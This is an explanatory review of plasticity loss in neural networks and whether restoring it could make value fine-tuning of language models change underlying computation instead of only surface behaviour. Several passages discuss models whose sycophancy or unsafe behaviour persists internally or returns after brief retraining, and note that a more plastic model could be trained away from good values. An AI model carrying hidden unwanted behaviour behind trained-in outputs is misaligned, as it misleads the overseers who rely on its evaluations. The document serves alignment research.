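# Restoring plasticity in trained networks to make value fine-tuning more than superficial

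## Plasticity, superficial fine-tuning and the proposal that joins them

Plasticity is a trained neural network's ability to learn new data within a fixed training budget. Networks that have trained for a long time can lose some of it. Researchers who train networks on changing streams of tasks (continual learning) or by trial and reward (reinforcement learning) have found several ways to restore it, many of which shrink, disturb or reset part of the network. A mostly separate group of researchers has found that training meant to give a language model good values often changes what the model writes without changing much of the underlying computation. Together, these findings suggest the proposal that restoring a model's plasticity before value training might let the training change more of that computation. Few experiments have tested this directly, and most of the evidence comes from experiments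 that measured something related.

### The stages of training

A network's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each of its units affects the next. A large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a score for how wrong the outputs are. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts a base model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush's name, then moves on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. A model with further training answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

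That further training comes in a few kinds. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on a much smaller set of example conversations. Preference optimization trains on pairs of answers in which the better one is labeled, and makes answers like it more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can be a second model trained on human preferences or a program that checks a math answer. Value fine-tuning is training after pretraining that is meant to change what a model aims at, endorses or refuses, and it can use any of these methods.

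### Measuring plasticity

To measure plasticity, researchers usually copy a checkpoint (the weights saved at some point in training) and train the copy on a task the network has not seen. After a fixed amount of training, they record how well the copy performs, discard it, and continue training the original. If later checkpoints learn the new task more slowly than earlier ones, the network has lost plasticity.

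Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, did this with small language models. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language. After every full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which they chose because it has little in common with the other eight. They scored each copy by the area under its loss curve, so a copy that learned early scored better than one that reached the same loss later. They report the score as a percentage change from the first cycle.

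The other common baseline is a freshly initialized network. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, taught an image classifier five new classes at a time until it had 100. Accuracy would fall on this problem even if plasticity didn't, because 100 classes are harder to tell apart than five. So at each stage they also trained a new network from scratch on the same classes. The continually trained network was more accurate at first but ended 5% less accurate than the new one. Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, examined the same kind of gap between pretrained and freshly initialized networks.

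Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, put the measurement into a formula. Start from weights θ, draw a random learning task with loss ℓ, run the optimizer for a fixed budget (two thousand steps in their experiments), and call the resulting weights θ*. Then

P(θ) = b − E[ℓ(θ*)]

where E is the average over tasks and b is the loss of some trivial baseline. The change in plasticity over training is P at the current weights minus P at the starting weights, and b cancels. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) uses a variant: the share of the removable error that a network eliminates within the budget, which keeps tasks with a high floor on their error from distorting the average.

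The choice of baseline matters a good deal when measuring plasticity in language models. A fresh network has no knowledge of English, so almost any pretrained model will learn a new English task faster. A model can therefore have lost plasticity relative to its own earlier checkpoints and still learn far better than a fresh network. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) measures plasticity as performance on a task after fine-tuning on it, but this score reflects the model's prior knowledge as well as how well it learned. Researchers can't easily replace fine-tuning with measurements of the network's internals either. *Local Redundancy* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the usual internal measures (the share of dead units, the size of the weights, and the effective rank of the network's features) correlate poorly with performance on new tasks.

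The counterpart of plasticity is stability, which means keeping what the network already learned while it learns something new. Catastrophic forgetting is a failure of stability, in which the network learns task B and gets much worse at task A. Loss of plasticity is a failure to learn task B properly, and a network can suffer from either without the other. Plasticity also differs from capacity, which is the range of functions a network can represent. Lyle and colleagues point out that a billion-parameter network may be able to represent a huge range of functions, but if all its units have saturated, gradient descent cannot reach them.

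Value fine-tuning should remove behaviors such as a habit of flattery while preserving the model's knowledge of subjects such as grammar and chemistry. A plasticity score measures how well the model learns the new behavior, but not whether it has lost the old one.

### Five meanings of "superficial"

Much of the argument about shallow fine-tuning goes back to the superficial alignment hypothesis. Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches it which format to answer in. Lambert thinks this is wrong, or at least badly out of date, because reinforcement learning on math problems can teach a base model long chains of reasoning that raise its scores on a range of other tests.

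Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that the hypothesis was never precise enough to settle. Some of its defenders point out that adaptation needs few examples (1,000 in one well-known case), others that it needs few changed parameters or only a good prompt. The paper brings these arguments under one measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes is enough. Program length is a useful measure of how little information an adaptation adds, but it can't show whether the change is shallow, because a few kilobytes might either disable an old mechanism or merely bypass it.

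People mean five different things when they call value fine-tuning "superficial". Suppose a developer trains a model not to flatter, using several thousand frank reviews of amateur short stories. The training appears to work, but it could still be superficial in any of the following ways.

| Sense of "superficial" | What the model does after training | Test that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Only style changes | Drops "What a wonderful story!" but still gives a weak story nine out of ten | Compare its judgments before and after training, ignoring tone |
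| Only the first output tokens change | Opens with criticism, but gushes if its reply already starts with a compliment | Compare its token probabilities with the base model's, position by position |
| The change is easily reversed | Stays frank until a few dozen gushing reviews in later training bring the habit back | Relearning test |
| It fails in unfamiliar situations | Is frank about stories and flatters people about their business plans | Try kinds of request absent from the training data |
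| Internal computation stays the same | Gives frank answers, while its middle layers still compute the pleasing one and a late layer suppresses it | Read and swap its internal activations |

Even tests of plain behavior can be hard to interpret. In one common test, a user disputes a correct answer, and the score is how often the model gives in. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) shows that this score combines how strongly the user's claim influences the model with how firmly the model held its answer, and that post-training changes the firmness far more. A model could therefore give in less often even if the user's claim influenced it as strongly as before.

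The position-by-position test comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They feed the same harmful answer to a base model and its safety-trained version, and at each token they compute the KL divergence, which measures how far apart the two models' next-token probabilities are. If the divergence is concentrated in the first few tokens, the training has mostly taught the model how to begin its answers. They add that depth may have other dimensions, such as whether safety survives later adaptation.

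Testing a model in unfamiliar situations requires some idea of which situations count as different, and this is not obvious for flattery from the model's behavior alone. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that flattering praise and flattering agreement correspond to separate directions in a model's activations, and that steering one does not affect the other. So a model that has stopped praising bad stories may still agree with false claims.

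Activation patching is the strongest tool for examining internal computation. The researcher records a model's activations in one run, inserts them into another, and checks whether the output changes. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), replacing late-layer activations from a prompt that contained a user's opinion with those from a prompt without it cut sycophantic answers by 36% in a Llama model. Running the same patches before and after value fine-tuning would show whether the same computation still produces the answers. Probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from the activations, give weaker evidence. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes training that kept sycophancy from rising, after which a refitted probe could still read the concept. But a model may well need to represent flattery to avoid it, so a readable concept does not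 prove that the old computation survived.

### The relearning test

The relearning test comes from research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model. The tester fine-tunes the model on a small amount of the material it was supposed to unlearn, or on similar material, and measures how quickly the old behavior returns. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes a version that puts the material in the prompt instead of changing the weights.

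The speed of relearning means little without a baseline, because any capable model will learn to flatter from enough flattering examples. The right baseline, which *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets out formally, is a model that never saw the material and then gets the same further training. If the cleaned model relearns faster than this baseline, some of the original mechanism was probably still there.

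Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran a clean version of this test in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two nearly matched on both Korean and English text. When both models were then trained on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A randomly initialized network that had been trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. So two models can have almost identical outputs but differ a great deal in how quickly they can recover an ability. Korean is not a value, but the same could hold for the frank reviewer. It could give the right output at every token position in every situation anyone tries, and still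 return to flattery after a few steps of training.

The opposite can also happen. Training could thoroughly change how the model judges short stories, in a way that is hard to undo, without changing how it judges business plans.

The test has pitfalls. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) shows that the further training can itself teach the removed material, even to a model that never had it. Differences in answer length can also mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice until it misbehaved broadly, then on safe advice. It seemed to recover after only 40 examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

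Values are also harder to study because nobody has a clean reference model, meaning one never exposed to the unwanted behavior. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds that sycophancy is already well established by the end of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. A clean model would need pretraining text with the flattery filtered out, and it is hard to say what the filter should remove.

### The proposal as a chain of premises

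Rao and colleagues link the two literatures in their background section. They write that corrective fine-tuning may stop working if models lose the ability to update their representations, while too much plasticity may make alignment unstable. They offer this as motivation. Their experiments kept the base weights frozen and did not vary plasticity. The proposal needs five things to be true.

1. Pretrained language models have lost plasticity.
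2. That loss is why value fine-tuning stays superficial.
3. Some restoration method can recover the lost plasticity.
4. The recovered capacity will go into rewriting old computation.
5. The cost, in capabilities and in safety, is acceptable.

Held-out learning tasks like the Vietnamese one test the premise that language models have lost plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found a decline at the sizes they tested, up to 314 million non-embedding parameters. Experiments with resets and noise test the separate premise that plasticity can be restored. Most of them used small networks, though *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) applies two restoration methods to language models between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

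The causal claim, that lost plasticity keeps value fine-tuning shallow, is much harder to test. An experimenter would have to vary plasticity, hold the fine-tuning fixed, and measure how deeply the model changed. Han and colleagues come close. They varied a pretraining setting and fine-tuned the resulting models on twelve tasks, including one safety task. But they scored the harmfulness of the outputs, so their results don't show whether the better models had changed more deeply.

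The premise is also in tension with one reason people call fine-tuning superficial, which is that it takes so few examples. A model that changes its behavior after 1,000 examples does not seem to have trouble learning. Learning may have been easy, and the change shallow, because pretraining had already supplied a persona, such as a polite refuser or a frank critic, and fine-tuning only had to select it.

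Other explanations do not involve lost plasticity. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the first-token pattern from the training objective, under which later tokens get very little gradient because the base model tends to continue a response consistently once it is well under way. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged training, with no reset or added noise, suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference optimization did. A better training procedure can therefore reduce at least this kind of shallowness.

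Plasticity research provides the least evidence for the premise that recovered capacity would go into rewriting old computation. Its standard measure is the loss on a new task, which a network can lower by building a new mechanism beside the old one. Relearning tests and activation patching after a restoration step would provide the relevant evidence. The method could also work even if the theory behind it is false. Noise or a partial reset might damage the old flattery circuit directly, and retraining might then never rebuild it, even in a network that had lost no plasticity. Lee and colleagues' randomly initialized student is the extreme case, since it had no old circuit to keep.

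Whether the damage is acceptable depends on how much else it removes and on who trains the model next, because a network that has become easier to train toward good values may also have become easier to train away from them.

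## Why small networks stop learning, and regularizers that prevent it

Most of what researchers know about plasticity loss comes from small image classifiers and game-playing agents, which need little enough compute that researchers can train them hundreds of times. A company whose data grows every day would like to continue training yesterday's model instead of starting again from random weights. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested how this affects accuracy. They trained an 18-layer classifier on half of their training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then continued on the full set. A second network of the same design started fresh on the full set. Both fitted the training images equally well, but under plain gradient descent the warm-started network classified 51.7% of held-out images correctly, compared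 with 56.2% for the fresh one. Under Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's step using running averages of its gradients, the scores were 74.4% and 78.0%.

The gap nearly vanished under Adam on an easier set of house-number photographs, and it was small throughout for logistic regression, whose loss has no bad local minima. On CIFAR-10 the gap persisted. Even a few passes over the half set caused damage, and when images arrived 1,000 at a time, the gap widened as the data grew.

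Ash and Adams then tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Some warm-started networks did match the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights. So ordinary training can overwrite a network's earlier solution, but this saves little time over training from scratch.

Those networks could still fit their training data and only generalized worse. Dohare and colleagues found a more severe decline on Continual ImageNet, their much longer series of tasks. Each task was to tell apart two classes of photographs drawn from 1,000, such as cats and houses, or stop signs and school buses. For each one, the network trained on 1,200 images for 250 passes and was then tested on 200 new images. The tasks do not get harder, so falling test accuracy means the network is learning less well. The networks reached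 up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a linear classifier or worse. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), reports a fall from 89% to 77%.

They also saw a collapse in reinforcement learning with PPO, an algorithm that developers use to train language models on human feedback. A simulated ant got better at walking for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps, it failed every episode. The task stayed the same, but in reinforcement learning the training data depends on the agent's own behavior, so the data shifts as the agent learns.

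Dohare and colleagues add that plasticity loss may not occur at all over a small number of tasks. A language model goes through one very long pretraining run and a few rounds of fine-tuning, which looks more like Ash and Adams's two-stage experiment than like 2,000 unrelated tasks.

### Proposed causes and their measures

Many of these networks use the ReLU activation function, which passes positive inputs through unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. If a unit's input is negative on every example, its output is always zero, no gradient reaches its incoming weights, and the unit stays as it is. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score the activity of unit i in a layer of H units as

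s_i = E|h_i(x)| / [(1/H) Σ_k E|h_k(x)|]

where h_i(x) is the unit's output on input x and E is the average over inputs. A unit of average activity scores 1. They call a unit τ-dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ, which they set to 0.1 in most of their comparisons.

In agents that learned Atari games, the share of dormant units rose steadily. The cause was investigated with an image classifier, whose dormant share fell when the labels were fixed but jumped each time they were shuffled. Dormant units mostly stayed dormant, and deleting them did not affect the agent's scores. A network with many dormant units was also worse than a fresh one at learning to imitate a stronger agent, although training had also changed that network in other ways.

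*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens just after the labels change. The network is confidently wrong, so the gradients are large, and they first erase the old predictions. During this phase, an update tends to push a unit's input in the same direction for every image. Some units die because their input becomes negative for every image, while others become "zombie" units, whose input is always positive, so the ReLU just copies it. Zombie units still pass gradients, but the network loses expressive power if it has too many, and the dormancy score does not detect them. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that in newer designs a unit's activity, which the score measures, is often a poor guide to how much the unit can still learn, and that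 resetting the quiet units did not restore an agent's learning on three simulated-dog tasks.

Units can also be active but redundant. To measure this, researchers collect a layer's outputs on many inputs into a matrix and compute its singular values, which give the strength of the matrix along each of its independent directions. With the values sorted from largest to smallest, the effective rank is

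srank = the smallest k for which (σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_n) ≥ 0.99

If a layer of 512 units has an effective rank of 50, 50 directions carry nearly everything it computes. Low-rank weights can also restrict the gradients. *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization* (Lewandowski, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case in which every training example pushes the weights in the same direction, even when the examples belong to different classes.

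A third possible cause is the size of the weights. Lewandowski and colleagues cite evidence from large-scale self-supervised training that overall weight size grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. At that rate, the weights are ten times larger at step 1,000,000 than at step 10,000. Adam's updates have a bounded size, so an update of the same size changes a weight by a tenth as much in relative terms. Normalization layers make this matter more. If a layer's outputs are rescaled to a standard size, doubling all its weights leaves the rescaled outputs unchanged, but a given update then rotates the weights only about half as far. The effective learning rate therefore falls even though the nominal rate stays the same. Large weights can also saturate attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on.

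Finally, the loss surface may become harder to descend. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its largest eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction of greatest curvature. If that eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, a step small enough to be safe in that direction makes almost no progress in the others. Lyle and colleagues (2023) compared a network trained by gradient descent with a copy that took random steps of the same size. The largest eigenvalues grew much faster under gradient descent, so moving away from the initial weights does not alone explain the damage. When later checkpoints were trained on new tasks, the loss fell more slowly but did not level off early at a high value. This suggests that a larger training budget could make up for some of the lost plasticity.

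Prakash, He and colleagues report in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that before a network fails on a new task, the Hessian at the start of that task has already lost most of its useful curvature. Gradient descent then has few directions in which to make progress.

### Why no single cause is enough

In 2023, Lyle and colleagues trained 128 agents on a range of tasks to test four of the simpler explanations for plasticity loss (weight size, weight rank, feature rank and the number of inactive units). They reasoned that if a quantity causes plasticity loss, it should correlate with it in the same direction on every task. But each of the four correlated positively with plasticity in one learning problem and negatively in another. For example, larger weights went with more plasticity loss on CIFAR-10 images but slightly less on images of handwritten digits.

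That test was probably too strict, as Lyle and colleagues in effect concede in their 2024 paper. A network whose units have all saturated receives no gradients, so its weights stop growing. The most damaged networks can then have smaller weights than healthier ones, even if weight growth did much of the damage. In the 2024 paper, they describe several independent mechanisms, any of which can do harm after the others are fixed. They add one that matters mainly when a network predicts numbers. Training toward targets with a large average value makes the network devote one dominant direction to that average, and it then learns new targets poorly.

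The optimizer can also stop a network from learning. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, and by default the second average adapts more slowly. Right after a sudden change of task, the first average is large while the second is still small, so Adam takes oversized steps that can kill most of a network's ReLU units. In the 2023 experiments, two changes to Adam's settings prevented this.

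Sudden changes seem to make most of these mechanisms worse. In the 2024 experiments, networks memorized random labels for images, and the experimenters replaced either a few labels at a time or all of them at once, keeping the total number of replacements equal. Replacing 1% at a time did little harm, but replacing 10% at a time caused a rapid decline. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) switched abruptly between random labelings of handwritten digits, and a small network's training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. They then faded the old labels into a uniform guess before fading in the new ones. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect when each transition took fifty stages (a step of 0.02), but two stages helped much less. Mixing examples from the old and new tasks in shifting proportions worked well on two text tasks.

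A theorem shows that if each small change moves the loss surface only slightly, gradient descent can follow the old minimum to its new position without getting trapped elsewhere. The proof assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped around each minimum and that every small change amounts to a near-identity linear transformation of the weights. Real tasks may not satisfy these assumptions.

Standard benchmarks therefore probably exaggerate how much plasticity a network loses in ordinary use, and the size of the loss varies between them. On scrambled images of handwritten characters, Liu and Mou's unprotected network lost only about 10% of its test accuracy over 100 abrupt changes, perhaps because it could reuse features learned earlier. Value fine-tuning resembles the harsher benchmarks in that it requires different answers to the same inputs, and according to the 2023 paper, networks lose plasticity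 most reliably when they must overwrite their earlier predictions. But fine-tuning a model to give frank reviews leaves nearly everything else it has learned intact, whereas a new set of random labels makes all the old ones useless.

### Regularizers and the causes they target

A regularizer adds a term to the loss, or a constraint to the network, that discourages some unwanted property. The oldest is weight decay, which counters weight growth. At each step, with learning rate η and strength λ, it shrinks the weights θ before the usual update:

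θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − (usual update)

Under plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, and many papers call it L2 regularization. On Continual ImageNet, it let the network trained by Dohare and colleagues keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. It did less well when they trained an agent to control a simulated ant, because the network's weights became so small that the agent could not settle on a good way of walking. Pulling the weights toward zero can also lower the rank of the weight matrices, so weight decay may reduce one cause of plasticity loss while worsening another.

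Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, pull toward the network's own initial weights θ₀ instead. Their method, L2 Init, adds

λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

to the loss. Weights that the current task needs stay where they are, while weights it does not need drift back to their starting values, from which training can recruit them again. The initial matrices have full rank, so this pull does not flatten the network. In a variant, Kumar and colleagues drew a fresh set of random weights to pull toward at every step, and it did much worse. Random initial weights average zero, so on average that variant is a pull toward zero with noise added. Its failure suggests that the fixed starting point matters.

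Lewandowski and colleagues illustrate loss of plasticity with a tiny network in which the first task leaves one weight at a very small value a. If the second task depends on that weight, the gradient is proportional to a, and learning takes on the order of 1/a steps, or about a thousand when a = 0.001. Their spectral regularizer penalizes each weight matrix W according to how far its largest singular value, σ₁(W), is from one. This stops a few directions from dominating, but it does not by itself raise the small singular values.

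Parseval regularization constrains them all. Chung, Cherif and colleagues (2024), in *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, add

λ‖WWᵀ − sI‖²_F

for every layer except the last, where I is the identity matrix, s sets the scale and the subscript F denotes the sum of squared entries. The penalty is zero when the rows of W are at right angles to one another and have squared length s, in which case every singular value equals √s. Signals and gradients then pass through the matrix without any direction fading or blowing up. The cost is 1.8% to 11.4% more running time and a narrower range of functions that the network can compute, which Chung and colleagues widen again with an adjustable scale on each unit's output.

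Chung and colleagues tested the penalty on agents in a grid maze whose goal moved every 40,000 steps. With the penalty, agents made progress on almost every task. With layer normalization, L2 Init or shrink-and-perturb, they often stayed at a success rate of zero. The penalty also gave the largest improvement on sequences of ten simulated robot-arm tasks. When Chung and colleagues tested its two parts separately, keeping the rows at right angles helped more than controlling their length, though the combination was best.

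Layer normalization acts on the signals. For each input, it takes the vector z of values entering a layer's activation functions and replaces it with

(z − mean(z)) / sd(z)

so that the values always have mean 0 and variance 1. This makes it harder for a change of task to push a unit's input permanently to one side. Of the interventions in Lyle and colleagues' 2023 paper, those that smooth the loss surface, such as this one, preserved the most plasticity, and adding layer normalization to a standard agent raised its scores across a suite of 57 Atari games. Dohare and colleagues, on the other hand, list normalization among the popular techniques that made plasticity loss worse in their tests. The 2024 paper offers a partial reconciliation: networks with normalization layers still deteriorate as their weights grow. Layer normalization combined with weight decay dealt with both problems, and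 in several supervised tests accuracy rose over 20 successive tasks. In reinforcement learning, weight decay got in the way, so there the authors used normalization without it.

The most direct remedy for dormant units is an activation function that cannot get stuck at zero. Leaky ReLU gives negative inputs a small slope instead of zero. Concatenated ReLU outputs both max(z, 0) and max(−z, 0), so one of the two is active whenever z is not zero, but it doubles the number of inputs to the next layer. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that agents stop learning good policies as they cycle through a series of Atari games, and used concatenated ReLU as a remedy. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, concatenated ReLU did well on four image problems but failed completely on the fifth, whose tasks alternated between five new classes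 and one. Sokar and colleagues also found only a mild reduction in dormancy when they replaced ReLU.

### How the regularizers compare

*Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Farias and Jozefiak, 2024) compares several of these methods on the same four problems, with each method tuned separately. One problem scrambles the pixels of handwritten digits differently in each of 2,400 tasks. Two require the network to memorize random labels, one for 1,200 digit images over 100 tasks and the other for 128 CIFAR-10 images over 50 tasks. The last is a 500-task version of Continual ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy over the final tenth of the tasks, first under plain gradient descent and then under Adam. Guessing would score about 10% on the first three problems and 50% on the last.

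| Method | Scrambled digits | Random labels, digits | Random labels, CIFAR-10 | Continual ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% / 64% | 11% / 11% | 18% / 15% | 78% / 58% |
| Weight decay | 82% / 88% | 80% / 95% | 95% / 97% | 83% / 80% |
| L2 Init | 83% / 88% | 91% / 96% | 97% / 98% | 83% / 83% |
| Layer normalization | 69% / 66% | 14% / 11% | 96% / 96% | 82% / 58% |

Weight decay and L2 Init each prevent most of the collapse, and L2 Init does at least as well as weight decay in every column. Layer normalization alone prevents the collapse in the network that memorizes CIFAR-10 labels but does almost nothing for the one that memorizes digit labels. Liu and Mou's network for random digit labels also had layer normalization, and its accuracy still fell to chance. Weight decay and L2 Init need careful tuning, however. Raising the strength of L2 Init to ten times its best value cut accuracy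 by at least 72 percentage points.

The ranking changes with transformers, the architecture behind language models. Farias and Jozefiak trained a one-layer transformer on Shakespeare's *The Tempest* 500 times, scrambling the vocabulary differently each time. Without any intervention, the average loss rose from 1.82 on the first 50 tasks to 3.01 on the last 50. L2 Init ended at 1.53 and weight decay at 0.31. When they applied weight decay only to the attention weights, the loss fell from 0.19 to 0.11. But on a transformer that classifies images, L2 Init reached 92% training accuracy over the final tasks, while weight decay reached 81%.

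In Liu and Mou's comparison, spectral regularization did very well on the two text tasks but was erratic on images. Weight decay kept an 18-layer image network near perfect accuracy but failed on the text tasks, which also used a small transformer. The two groups used different tasks and models, and either difference could explain why they disagree about weight decay on text. A developer could not use these results to choose a method for a language model without testing it on that model.

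Wider networks lost less plasticity in experiments by Dohare and colleagues and by Lyle and colleagues, but even the largest ones lost some. When Farias and Jozefiak made their text transformer 16 times larger and trained it on more text, the share of inactive units under weight decay rose from 0.06% to 32.9%.

### Prevention and cure

In nearly all of these experiments, the regularizer was in place from the first task onward. The results show that it can prevent plasticity loss, but they provide little evidence about whether it can restore plasticity to a network that has already lost it. The closest thing to a test of adding a regularizer late had a discouraging result. Ash and Adams applied weight decay and two other regularizers in both rounds of training. Accuracy improved, but a fresh network with the same regularization still did better than the warm-started one.

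These methods are harder to use for changing the values of a finished language model, because fine-tuning is short. Over 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, the formula above gives a total shrinkage of about 0.1% from the decay. A far higher learning rate or far more steps would shrink the weights much more, but would also start to erase what the model knows. Layer normalization offers nothing new, since large language models already use it or something similar. Replacing the activation function would break the existing weights' computation, and a strong Parseval penalty would have a similar effect on any weight matrix that is far from orthogonal.

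Applying L2 Init to a pretrained model requires choosing which weights count as the initial ones. Pulling toward the random weights from before pretraining would gradually remove the model's knowledge along with its flattery. Pulling toward the pretrained weights would protect that knowledge, but it would also protect the old computation, so the formula that keeps small networks plastic would make value fine-tuning shallower. Kumar and colleagues note that an established method against forgetting works in much the same way, by pulling toward the weights from the end of the previous task.

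Gradual change is the only remedy here that a developer could easily apply to a finished model, since it only affects the order and mixture of the training data. A developer could start with conversations close to what the model already produces and slowly raise the share of frank reviews. In Liu and Mou's theory, though, this works because the network adjusts its old solution as the task changes and never has to abandon it. This helps the model learn the new behavior quickly, but gives no reason to expect the old computation to disappear.

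## Resets, noise and added units in small networks

Most of the remedies so far act a little at every training step, so they have to be in place before a network loses its plasticity. Other methods directly change a trained network by reinitializing some of its weights, adding noise to them, or adding new units. A developer could apply one of these once, just before value fine-tuning.

Resets, noise or added units might deepen value fine-tuning by giving the network fresh units to learn with, or by breaking the old computation so that training has to build a replacement. Studies of these methods did not check whether the old computation could be recovered afterward, so any conclusion about values has to be inferred from how each method changes the weights.

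### Recycling idle units

Sokar and colleagues used their dormancy score to build a method called ReDo (for "recycling dormant neurons"). At regular intervals during training, ReDo computes every unit's score. If a unit scores at or below the threshold τ, ReDo randomly redraws its incoming weights the same way they were drawn at the start of training and sets its outgoing weights to zero.

The zeros keep the network's outputs the same. Each unit in the next layer receives a sum

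Σ_i v_i h_i(x)

where h_i(x) is the output of unit i on input x, and v_i is the weight of the connection from it. If unit i is completely dormant, h_i(x) is zero for every input, and its term adds nothing. After the reset, h_i(x) is often nonzero but v_i is zero, so the term still adds nothing. The unit can now learn, however. The gradient for v_i is proportional to h_i(x), so v_i starts to move, and once it has moved, gradients reach the incoming weights too.

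ReDo leaves the network's outputs unchanged only if τ is zero. Sokar and colleagues mostly used 0.1, which performed better, but at that setting ReDo also recycles units that were contributing a little. Since a unit's score is an average, ReDo can also recycle units that matter a lot but only rarely. Suppose a unit outputs 20 on one input in a thousand and zero on the rest, in a layer where the average output is 1. Its score is 0.02, so ReDo would recycle it. In a language model, such a unit might help to recall an obscure fact.

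The main test used 17 Atari games and DQN, an agent that learns to predict the future reward from each action. Sokar and colleagues varied the replay ratio, which is the number of training updates per step of play. As the ratio rose from 0.25 to 2, the ordinary agent's scores collapsed, while agents with ReDo benefited from the extra updates. At a ratio of 1, ReDo also did better than weight decay or periodic resets of one late layer. ReDo hardly changes the network's outputs, so the agent has little to recover from after each round. Learning collapsed when the researchers instead recycled random units or the most active ones, starting with 10% of units every 1,000 steps, so the benefit in this setting depended on sparing active units.

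Continual backpropagation, a method from Dohare and colleagues, resets units more steadily. It rates each unit by a running average of its activity multiplied by the size of its weights, and after every example it reinitializes a small fraction of the lowest-rated units, again with zero outgoing weights. Unlike ordinary training, it appeared to maintain plasticity indefinitely. But the reset rate is fixed, so the method keeps replacing units even when all the units in a layer are useful.

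ReDo and continual backpropagation both compare a unit with others in its layer. Farias and Jozefiak compare it with its own past. Their method, self-normalized resets, counts the examples since a unit last gave a nonzero output, and resets the unit if so long a silence would be very unlikely given its record:

reset unit i if P(A_i ≥ a_i) ≤ η

Here a_i is the length of the current silence, A_i is a typical gap between firings for that unit, and η is a small threshold. With η at 1%, a unit that normally fires on half of all examples is reset after 7 silent ones, because (1/2)⁷ is about 0.8%. A unit that normally fires on one example in a hundred is reset after about 460. A unit for obscure facts would therefore be much less likely to be reset than under ReDo.

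Farias and Jozefiak report that self-normalized resets did better than the competing methods on the four image problems in their comparison and on the scrambled Shakespeare text. They also prove that gradient descent can keep failing on a single ReLU unit, even with weight decay, when an adversary chooses the targets after seeing the unit's initial weights. If the unit is also reset according to an idealized rule, they show that its average excess error shrinks toward zero.

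These tests involve long series of tasks. In *FIRE*, a more recent comparison, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on data that arrived in stages and scored them on held-out images. ReDo, continual backpropagation and self-normalized resets all did poorly. Han and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that keeping a network trainable only slightly improves how well it generalizes. Generalization matters for values because a model that learns to be frank about short stories should also be frank about business plans.

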